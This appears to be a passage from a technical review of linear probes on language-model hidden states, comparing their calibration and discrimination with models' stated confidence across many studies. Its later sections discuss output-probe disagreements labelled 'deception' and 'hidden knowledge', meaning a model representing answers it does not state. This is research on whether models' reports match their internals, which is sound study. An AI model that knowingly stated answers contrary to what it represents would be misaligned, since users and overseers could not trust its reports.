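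| GSM8K (1,319) | **0.036**, 0.039 | **0.038**, 0.039 | 0.029, **0.025** |
| MATH-500 (500) | **0.037**, 0.050 | **0.047**, 0.074 | 0.022, **0.019** |
| AIME (90) | **0.109**, 0.154 | **0.058**, 0.090 | 0.097, **0.055** |
| MMLU (1,000) | **0.100**, 0.120 | **0.099**, 0.103 | 0.088, **0.075** |
| GPQA (198) | **0.107**, 0.121 | 0.157, **0.124** | 0.146, **0.090** |

The probe beat the best of four output scores on all seven datasets for Olmo, on five for Qwen and on none for gpt-oss-20b. Choosing the best score on the test data slightly favours the output, but this can't explain the result for gpt-oss-20b, because that model's raw stated confidence, which uses no labels, beat the probe on five of the seven datasets.

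A likely reason is that gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, can start working on a question before it gives its confidence. Even its "Yes" or "No" replies took about as much computation as an ordinary answer. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, ran with its reasoning switched off. The probe takes less computation than generating one token, but it has to judge the question before the model has tried to solve it. For gpt-oss-20b, the comparison is therefore partly between a quick estimate and a slow one. A probe on the hidden state after the reasoning might do better.

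Recalibration made a large difference to the other two models. On TriviaQA, it lowered the Brier score of Olmo's stated confidence from 0.272 to 0.184, while the probe scored 0.110. This removed a little over half of the gap between them, about the same share as in the study by Xi and colleagues. On SimpleQA, recalibration lowered the Brier score of Qwen's stated confidence from 0.467 to 0.027, which was better than the probe's score.

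However, neither source had much skill in that last case. Qwen's average success rate on SimpleQA was 3.1%. Always forecasting 3.1% would give a Brier score equal to the variance of the success rates, which can't exceed 0.031 × 0.969 = 0.030. The probe scored 0.0306, which is no better. On GPQA, the other dataset where Qwen's probe lost, the probe had only 348 training questions, compared with 7,473 for TriviaQA.

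Yang and colleagues also measured agreement among 20 sampled answers. Without recalibration, agreement had a better Brier score than the probe in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, including GSM8K for all three models. It did much worse than the probe on SimpleQA, scoring 0.114 for Olmo against the probe's 0.013. Measuring agreement also requires generating 20 answers, so it is impractical for deciding in advance how much computation to spend on a question.

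### A probe on intermediate answers

Some studies report good results for probes but don't include an output baseline, so they can't show that the probe is better calibrated than the model. One example is *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes on six reasoning models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems. A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then tries another approach. The researchers split the reasoning into segments that each contain an answer, and trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each segment to predict whether that answer was right.

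The probe can have a hidden layer, but the best settings often had none, which makes the probe linear. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.14. Across all models and datasets, ECEs ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 and Brier scores from 0.07 to 0.23. Three of the 24 ECEs are 0.13 or 0.14, although the paper's text describes the ECEs as below 0.1.

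These low ECEs are a little surprising, because the training gave right and wrong answers different weights. Suppose 80% of the answers are right. The basic weighting multiplies the loss for right answers by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so that both groups count equally. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the expected loss is then lowest when the probe gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.8/(0.25 × 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5. The loss also includes an adjustable factor that can cancel this weighting. Zhang and colleagues ranked the probes by validation accuracy, which tends to favour settings that cancel it. This may be why the final probabilities were close to the observed frequencies.

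The study does show that the probe's output is useful, because stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough in an intermediate answer saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. An obvious baseline for a direct comparison would be to ask the model for its confidence at the same points and recalibrate its answers.

### Training the model to state better numbers

If the model's stated probabilities are worse because its training never rewarded accurate ones, changing the reward should narrow the gap. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), a method by Damani and colleagues that Sarfati and colleagues describe, also trains the model to state a confidence and subtracts its squared error:

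Reward = y − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the stated probability. A correct answer at 90% gets 0.99, a correct answer at 50% gets 0.75, and a wrong answer at 90% gets −0.81.

If an answer has probability q of being correct, the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Subtracting this from q gives the expected reward:

q² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, the best p is therefore q. The expected reward is then q², which rises with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, rather than a worse answer with a low p.

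The log score would not guarantee this. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the natural log of the probability given to the actual outcome, then an answer with a 0.5 chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, even when the model states that probability honestly. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated probability of 0, gets a reward of 0, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer deliberately.

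The forecasting prompt for Eternis-Forecaster describes the same reward, except that it subtracts 1 in every case. The model was still overconfident in all the tests, so telling a model about a scoring rule in the prompt is evidently not enough to calibrate its probabilities.

*ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the tokens that state the model's confidence. If the model gives probability πₖ to writing the confidence cₖ, the loss is Σ πₖ(cₖ − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, a model that is equally likely to write 60% or 80% for a correct answer has a loss of 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.10. For answers that are right 80% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes 80%. The loss is differentiable with respect to each πₖ, so ordinary fine-tuning can reduce it without reinforcement learning.

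Sarfati and colleagues compared linear probes with a calibration-trained model on math problems. The model's calibration training used DCPO, a method by Ma and colleagues that trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. The probes use the hidden state just before the final answer. Sarfati and colleagues trained them on 3,999 problems from MATH and tested them on 580 answers to 145 harder competition problems.

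| Qwen3-8B | Measure | Probe | Best output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DCPO | AUROC | 0.894 | 0.752 (token probabilities) |
| Without DCPO | ECE | 0.083 | 0.270 (token probabilities, isotonic) |
| With DCPO | AUROC | 0.929 | 0.865 (token probabilities) |
| With DCPO | ECE | 0.143 | 0.125 (stated probability, isotonic) |

Without DCPO, the raw probe was much better calibrated than the recalibrated token probabilities. With DCPO, the recalibrated stated probability had a lower ECE than the probe, although the probe still ranked answers better. The paper reports an ECE difference of 0.040, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.074, but the two ECEs it lists differ by only 0.018. Both figures favour the stated probability, but the size of its advantage is less clear.

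The table doesn't show how much DCPO improved the stated probabilities. The model without DCPO was never asked for a probability, so the baseline is a different kind of output. The stated probabilities were also recalibrated with isotonic regression, while the probe's were not, and there are no Brier scores for either. The result therefore shows that a model trained with DCPO can state probabilities that, after recalibration, are at least as well calibrated as a raw probe's, but it doesn't show that training alone achieved this.

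A model can also learn to state a probe's scores as its confidence. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on scores from their probe. On the three datasets not used in training, the average Brier score of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.468 to 0.147, compared with 0.236 after isotonic regression on the original stated confidence and 0.117 for the probe. The comparison is inexact because the fine-tuned model wrote its own answers, but fine-tuning closed about nine tenths of the gap between the original stated confidence and the probe. Most of the probe's advantage on these datasets can therefore be transferred to the model's stated confidence.

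### The results side by side

This table includes the earlier results from Xi and colleagues and from Radharapu and colleagues' study of language-model judges. The last three rows show the number of datasets on which each source had the lower Brier score.

| Study and model | Task (answers tested) | Output baseline | Recalibration of the output | Measure | Probe | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
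| Sarfati and colleagues, Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Forecasting (3,020) | Stated | None | ECE | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Same, GLM-4.7-Flash | Forecasting (2,960) | Stated | None | ECE | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| Same, GLM-4.5-Air | Forecasting (2,960) | Stated | None | ECE | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Same, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics (580) | Token-level | Isotonic | ECE | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Same, Qwen3-8B with DCPO | Mathematics (580) | Stated | Isotonic | ECE | 0.143 | 0.125 |
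| Radharapu and colleagues, six judges | JudgeBench | Stated | None | ECE | 0.085 | 0.162 |
| Radharapu and colleagues, six judges | RewardBench | Stated | None | ECE | 0.129 | 0.040 |
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Qwen3.5-9B | Mixed tasks | Computed confidence | Platt, also for the probe | ECE | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| Same | Mixed tasks | Computed confidence | Platt, also for the probe | Brier | 0.184 | 0.187 |
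| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA (10,000) | Stated | Isotonic | Brier | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Xi and colleagues, Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA (10,000) | Stated | Isotonic | Brier | 0.105 | 0.188 |
| Yang and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B | Seven datasets | Best of stated and P(True) | Isotonic or none | Datasets won | 7 | 0 |
| Same, Qwen3-8B | Seven datasets | Best of stated and P(True) | Isotonic or none | Datasets won | 5 | 2 |
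| Same, gpt-oss-20b | Seven datasets | Best of stated and P(True) | Isotonic or none | Datasets won | 0 | 7 |

In the rows without recalibration, the probe does worse only on RewardBench, where stated confidence happened to match the judges' accuracy. The rows with recalibration show mixed results. The probe's largest leads in those rows are in the study by Xi and colleagues and on the mathematics problems without DCPO. In both cases, the probe reads the hidden state after the model has finished reasoning.

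All of these results come from open-weight models, because the companies behind most leading commercial models don't give outside researchers access to hidden states. The complementarity study, for example, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash using only their outputs and ran its probes on Qwen3.5-9B. A company could run the comparison on its own models, but until one publishes the results, the open-weight results are only weak evidence about commercial models, since with the same method the probe won all seven comparisons on Olmo and none on gpt-oss-20b.

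## Does a probe stay calibrated on new kinds of questions?

A probe gets its scale from labelled examples, and most of the comparisons so far tested it on questions similar to those examples. In use, the questions may differ from the training questions in three ways:

- *The base rate changes.* For example, the model gets 70% of the training questions right but only 10% of the new ones.
- *The wording or format changes.* The new questions may contain typos, be in French, or ask for an open answer instead of a choice between options.
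- *The subject changes.* A probe trained on trivia may have to judge answers about medicine or mathematics.

If only the base rate changes, calibration gets worse but discrimination doesn't. AUROC compares one right answer with one wrong answer at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. New wording or a new subject can have the same effect if it shifts all the probe's logits by a similar amount. If typos lower every logit by 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.55 and 0.5 becomes 0.12, but their order stays the same. But new wording or a new subject can also change the order, which recalibration can't fix.

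### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a probe scores 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. It gives a probability of 0.9 to 600 answers, 540 of them right, and 0.4 to the other 400, 160 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated on these answers.

In a second set, only 10% of answers are right, so there are 6,300 wrong answers for every 700 right ones, 21 times as many as before. The probe rated 60 of the original 300 wrong answers at 0.9, so if it treats the new ones the same way, it rates 1,260 of them at 0.9. It still rates 540 right answers at 0.9, but they are now only 30% of the 1,800 answers with that probability.

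The general rule uses *odds*, p/(1 − p). Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with hidden state h is right are

odds = [frequency of h among right answers / frequency of h among wrong answers] × π/(1 − π)

If the base rate changes to π′ and nothing else changes, the part in brackets stays the same. Therefore

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Here the base-rate odds fall from 7/3 to 1/9, so the multiplier is 1/21. A reading of 0.9 has odds of 9. Multiplying those by 1/21 gives odds of 0.43, which is a probability of 0.30. The same calculation turns the reading of 0.4 into 0.03.

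For a probe with a sigmoid, this correction only subtracts ln 21, or about 3.04, from the constant b. The weights stay the same, and so does the AUROC, which is 0.79 on both sets. On the second set, the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.076. Always forecasting 10% scores 0.09, so the probe beats that constant forecast only after the correction.

### When the correction does harm

The correction assumes that the distribution of hidden states has not changed among right answers or among wrong answers. This assumption is often false, because whatever changes the base rate usually affects the hidden states too.

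Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about famous people correctly and 10% of questions about obscure people. A probe that has learned to distinguish the two kinds of question gives 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. If three quarters of the training questions are about famous people, the base rate is 70%. On a new set with only obscure people, the base rate is 10%, and the probe's 0.1 is already correct. Correcting for the change in base rate would lower it to about 0.005. Xi and colleagues' probe seems to have adapted in this way on one dataset, where its probabilities fell along with the model's accuracy.

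The correction also requires the new base rate. One way to estimate it without labels is to look at the share r of answers that score above some threshold. If t is the share of right answers above the threshold in the training data, and u is the share of wrong answers above it, then

π′ = (r − u)/(t − u)

In the first example, t is 0.771, u is 0.2 and r is 0.257, so the formula gives 0.10, which is the true base rate. In the example with famous people, it gives −0.35. A base rate can't be negative, so this result shows that the assumption has failed, but a wrong estimate can also look plausible.

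*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a severe calibration failure in probes that use a model's hidden states to estimate whether it has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Their ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Accuracy on that benchmark was only 14% with the old threshold, compared with 87% with a threshold chosen on the benchmark itself. These figures add up to about 100%, so the old threshold may have put nearly every case in the rarer class and the new one nearly every case in the more common class. If so, the 87% is not evidence that the probe separates the two classes well.

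The label-free estimate couldn't correct this probe because it relies on the share of cases above a threshold that no longer works. Recalibrating with labels helped only where the base rate had changed, and made accuracy slightly worse elsewhere.

### How many new labels does a fresh Platt fit need?

With labelled answers from the new set, a researcher can refit Platt scaling without knowing which kind of change occurred. The base-rate correction is a special case of Platt scaling, with a = 1 and c = −3.04 when the raw score is the logit. Temperature scaling is not enough because it can't move a probability across 0.5, as this correction does when it lowers 0.9 to 0.30.

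The probe in the first example gives only two different scores, so a Platt fit simply reproduces the share of right answers at each score. This makes it easy to calculate the effect of sampling error:

| New labels | Average increase in Brier score from sampling error | 95% margin around the 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0024 | ±0.18 |
| 300 | 0.0008 | ±0.10 |
| 1,250 | 0.0002 | ±0.05 |

Using the old scale adds 0.19 to the Brier score, and recalibrating with 100 labels removes almost all of that increase. But finding out whether the highest-scoring answers are right 20% or 40% of the time takes several hundred labels, and more if high scores are rare. Shi and colleagues recalibrated with just over 100 examples, while *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* set aside 2,000 for temperature scaling.

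Recalibrated output probabilities can also lose calibration on new kinds of questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that recalibrates token-level probabilities using agreement among a model's sampled answers. When the method was fitted on one mathematics dataset and applied to another, its average ECE and Brier score were worse than those of the raw token probabilities. Stated probabilities need no training data but vary with the prompt.

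### Altered wording

Haller and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and nine other models on statements altered by one to five typos, stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), translation into French or Spanish, or negation.

To measure how unusual each version was, they used *perplexity*, which is higher when a model gives the words of a text lower probabilities. They then fitted a line to the AUROC at different levels of perplexity. A steeper negative slope means that discrimination deteriorates faster as the text becomes less ordinary. These are slopes for simple factual statements:

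| Model | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.19 |

Whether P(True) deteriorated more than the linear probe depended on the model. P(True) deteriorated faster for four of the ten models, more slowly for four, and at about the same rate for two. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) deteriorated less than the probe on all four datasets.

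A method that starts near chance can have a flat slope without being robust, because it has little discrimination to lose. The linear probe for Gemma 3 4B has a slope of zero with no measurable error on all four datasets, which looks more like a failure to learn than robustness to typos.

The effect also depended on the type of change. Negation had no effect on the linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B but noticeably lowered the AUROC of P(True). Translation hurt performance more than the perplexity of the translated text would suggest.

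Each altered version had its own newly trained probe, so the slopes show how much information about truth remains in the hidden states, not how much a fixed probe's calibration would change. But where even a newly trained probe separates true from false less well, recalibrating an old one is unlikely to restore the lost separation.

### From trivia to cities and mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested fixed probes on new subjects. Their probes read the hidden state at the end of the question. Each probe's direction is the difference between the average hidden state for questions the model answers correctly and the average for those it answers incorrectly. They learned this direction from TriviaQA for each of six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it to five other datasets.

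They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that had the same TriviaQA labels but only an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text. These are the average AUROCs across the six models:

| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
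| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The probe carried over well to questions about people and cities, and less well to those about medals. On GSM8K's math word problems, it was close to guessing. The same probe did well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so it does not fail on all mathematics. The word problems require several steps, and a probe that uses only the question has to predict whether the model will get every step right.

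Training on more trivia questions didn't help with GSM8K. On the other datasets, 160 training questions gave robust results, and 2,560 were enough to match the full set of about 48,500. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified about 66% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for the TriviaQA probes. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on these problems, but in a different direction from the one for trivia.

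The study tested whether a threshold chosen on TriviaQA still worked on other datasets. This is a rough check of whether the scores kept the same scale, but the study didn't convert them into probabilities, so it has no Brier scores or ECEs. For Ministral 8B on cities, the AUROC was 0.84, but the classifier was right only 50% of the time. The study's accuracies suggest that the test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If so, an AUROC of 0.84 implies that some threshold would have been right at least 72% of the time. Almost all the scores must have fallen on one side of the TriviaQA threshold, so their scale had shifted even though they still usually ranked right answers above wrong ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the same problem on simple arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 52%.

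### From simple statements to questions

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", and tested them on more complex material. For logical changes, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a weak standard because random guessing scores 0.5.

Probes for weaker models often failed on negated statements. When the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes for Llama 2 7B failed on all six topics. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on four topics, and those for the instruction-tuned 70B version succeeded on all six. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false statements above true ones, so correcting for the base rate would not help. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B also succeeded on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics.

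The study reports Brier scores for question answering but not for the logical changes, and shows them only in charts. Of the probes, a maximum-margin probe with Platt scaling, fitted only to the simple statements, had the best discrimination and calibration. Its results on multiple-choice questions were nearly the same whether all five worked examples in the prompt were right or three were wrong.

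The probe's probabilities helped only somewhat in separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B got 55% of its sampled trivia answers right. Among the answers to which the probe gave a probability above 0.5, 64% were right. Keeping only those answers retained about 93% of the right ones, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

On multiple-choice questions, probes trained on simple statements mostly had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the multiple-choice questions themselves.

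### A stronger baseline

Stated confidence was a weak baseline in the trivia study, where its average AUROC never exceeded 0.63. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) compared probes with the probability of the model's whole answer, which can be computed without labeled data. They trained more than 2,000 probes on data increasingly unlike the test questions. They scored each method by discarding the answers it trusted least first and tracking the quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

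These results are for Llama 3.1 8B on short answers. The probe is a small neural network that reads the activations of a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

| Training data | Probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| A range of other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
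| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The probe beat the answer's probability only on familiar data. No pure probe beat it on average in any of the shifted short-answer tests, and other linear probes could be substantially less robust than this one, depending on their training. On long answers, the answer's probability was useless even without a shift, and the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12 under a shift.

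The measure covers only ranking, so these results don't show which source is better calibrated. They also come from two fairly small models that weren't trained to reason at length. In Xi and colleagues' study of reasoning models, token probabilities did much worse than a probe.

Stacey and colleagues suggest combining the probe with the answer's probability, relying more on the probability as a question's hidden state gets further from the training data. On short answers, the combination ranked familiar questions slightly better than either alone and matched the answer's probability on distant ones.

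### Do probes only learn features of their dataset?

A probe can succeed by recognising which questions in its training set are hard, without detecting whether an answer is right. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* provided evidence of this in 2024, using Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Its probe, a small neural network on the last layer, did not transfer well from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones.

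Two further tests in that paper suggest that the probe relied heavily on the question. In the first, embeddings from separate models worked about as well as the hidden states. In the second, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options, kept the original labels, and fine-tuned a model on this data. Only the question could then help predict the label, yet this model did about as well as the probe.

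The trivia study is the best evidence that a probe can carry over to new kinds of questions. Its text classifier was slightly better than the probe on trivia but much worse on people, cities and arithmetic. If the probe had learned only what the question's text reveals, the classifier should have carried over equally well. The hidden states therefore contain something more general about whether the model will succeed. The 2024 probe may have failed to capture this because it used the last layer, which Stacey and colleagues found to be much less robust than the middle layers.

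However, the training data determine how much of this general signal a probe picks up. Most of the directions Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from their smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to each other, as one would expect if each reflected features of its own dataset. The direction learned from TriviaQA, which covers many topics, generalized best.

Across studies, probes transfer better within a type of task than between types. Yang and colleagues' probes worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently in other domains. Xi and colleagues' probe did well on new factual datasets, and Sarfati and colleagues' mathematics probe stayed fairly well calibrated on harder problems. Good calibration on a probe's own test set is therefore weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on a new task, even if it still ranks answers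 well there.

### What to check before relying on a probe

1. *Compare the average probability with the share of right answers.* This requires at least 100 labelled answers, drawn at random from the intended use. A large gap shows that the scale is wrong, although a small one doesn't prove that it is right.

2. *Measure the AUROC on the same answers.* If it is close to 0.5, a Platt fit will give every answer roughly the base rate, and the probe is useless for this purpose. If it is well above 0.5, refitting Platt scaling is worthwhile.

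3. *Recalibrate the model's own probabilities on the same labels.* The answer's probability should be among them, because it may beat a probe on unfamiliar questions. Fresh labels, or cross-validation, are necessary for the final scores.

4. *Leave whole datasets out when designing the probe.* Familiar data can hide bad choices. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of middle-layer and last-layer probes were 0.63 and 0.54 on familiar short answers, but 0.26 and −0.12 after training on one other dataset for the same task.

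5. *Check each subject and format separately.* Pooled results can hide errors in opposite directions.

6. *Repeat the checks when the questions change.* A sudden change in the share of answers above a threshold is a cheap warning that needs no labels. But a stable share is not proof of calibration, because the model's accuracy can fall without any change in the probe's scores.

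## Does a better-calibrated probe show what the model believes?

For the claim that Sting is a police officer, the model's output gives a probability of 0.70 and the probe gives 0.1. It is tempting to conclude that the model really believes he is not a police officer but says that he is. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The probe is better calibrated than the model's output.
2. The probe's information comes from the model's hidden states.
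3. Therefore, the model knows more than it says.

A probe is often better calibrated than the model's output when nobody has recalibrated the output, but this is weak evidence that the probe shows what the model believes. When Eternis-Forecaster gave a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 improves calibration, but the 0.70 comes from the researcher's labels, and the model may not represent it anywhere.

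Better discrimination is stronger evidence than better calibration, because recalibration can't produce it. Suppose a model states 95% for a large set of answers, and a probe separates the right ones from the wrong ones on new questions. The hidden states must then differ in some way related to correctness.

The second premise is only partly true. The hidden state is the probe's only input, but the probe's weights come from labelled examples. Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that these labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's belief. Even if all the information is in the hidden state, the model may not use it.

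### How probes and outputs disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance*, the 2023 study that the Sting example comes from, was an early test of this argument. It used two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets: yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false factual statements (CREAK). The output probabilities were token-level, and the probe was a logistic regression on the final hidden state of the last layer. The table gives accuracies in percent:

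| Dataset | Model | Output | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate in all six cases. A chart for GPT-J also shows the probe was well calibrated on every dataset, while the model's output was reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

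The last column is a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's own, with weights chosen on 500 validation examples. This average beat the probe in four cases, although the gains were small except on SciQ. If the probe had captured all the relevant information in the model, adding a less accurate source would not have helped, so the model's own probability must contain some information that the probe misses.

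The researchers then sorted the disagreements by how much probability each source gave to the right answer, dividing the scale at one third and two thirds. They describe three kinds:

- *Confabulation*: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain.
- *Deception*: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers took this word from earlier studies and make no claim about the model's intentions.
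- *Heterogeneity*: the probe and the output do well on different questions, so each is sometimes confidently right where the other is uncertain.

The Sting example counts as deception, since the output gives "no" a probability of only 0.20 and the probe gives it 0.9. But such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, and the opposite case, where the output was right and the probe wrong, was almost as common. Only CREAK had many such cases, and it also had many of the opposite kind.

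The study concludes that probes outperform the model's output probabilities mostly because they are better calibrated on uncertain answers, and seldom because they give a low probability to a false answer that the output rates as very likely. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases. If the output gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.90 and the probe gives it 0.45, the probe is scored as right and the output as wrong, even though 0.45 is close to even odds.

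The researchers also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with true answers. The fine-tuned model's output was 6.9% more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, while the probe was 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ. The probe's advantage mostly disappeared once the model, like the probe, had learned from labelled examples.

The prompts may have been poor. On CREAK, both models' outputs were barely better than guessing, and the researchers think better prompts probably exist, especially for that dataset. On BoolQ, both models' outputs had exactly the same accuracy, perhaps because both models gave the same answer to nearly every question.

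The models are also old (GPT2-XL is from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021), and neither had post-training. In newer models, calibration can't fully explain the probe's lead, because Xi and colleagues' probe kept a large lead after recalibration. Probes don't always lead in these models, though, since gpt-oss-20b's own probabilities beat the probe on all seven of Yang and colleagues' datasets.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

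A definition of knowledge based on ranking avoids the problem of scale. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one. A model's knowledge, according to some scoring method, is

K = share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score

Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a method that orders five of them correctly has K = 0.83. Like AUROC, K depends only on the order of the scores. The model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its internal computations gives a clearly higher K than every score based on its output probabilities.

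The researchers tested three open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and used another language model to mark them right or wrong. If the correct answer was missing, they added it. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on the hidden states of question-answer pairs from about 2,000 other questions. The output scores were the answer's probability, its length-adjusted probability, and P(True).

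The probe had the highest K for all three models. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. Luck is an unlikely explanation if there were many candidates, because with 100 different wrong answers, a random ranking puts the correct one first only about 1% of the time.

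This is better evidence for hidden knowledge than a calibration gap, but the definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and the study tried only three. The probe also learned from labelled questions of the same four types, so it may have picked up general patterns, such as that a record label with many artists is more often the right answer. Such a pattern would improve the ranking even if the model had no knowledge of the particular artist. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the method, since Xi and colleagues' probe, which reads the hidden state before the answer, ranked answers to the same question only weakly.

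### Could the probe work out the answer itself?

A probe might also succeed by learning the task from its labels, using the hidden state only as a description of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. In the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's assigned part of speech.

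They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorising random tags. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags.

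But control accuracy also depends on the representation being probed. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method for a related reason. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it look unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

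The original control task doesn't carry over directly to probes for truth, because each statement usually appears only once and memorising random labels for the training statements doesn't help with new ones. A useful control must assign random labels to something that recurs, such as a topic or a position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of thought recovers an answer. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.28 higher than the controls' for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

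For some facts, simple algebra shows that a linear probe can't work out the answer alone. Suppose a hidden state represents a city and a country separately, and the probe's logit is a score for the city plus a score for the country plus a constant b. To classify four statements correctly, it needs

Paris + France + b > 0 and Tokyo + Japan + b > 0

Paris + Japan + b < 0 and Tokyo + France + b < 0

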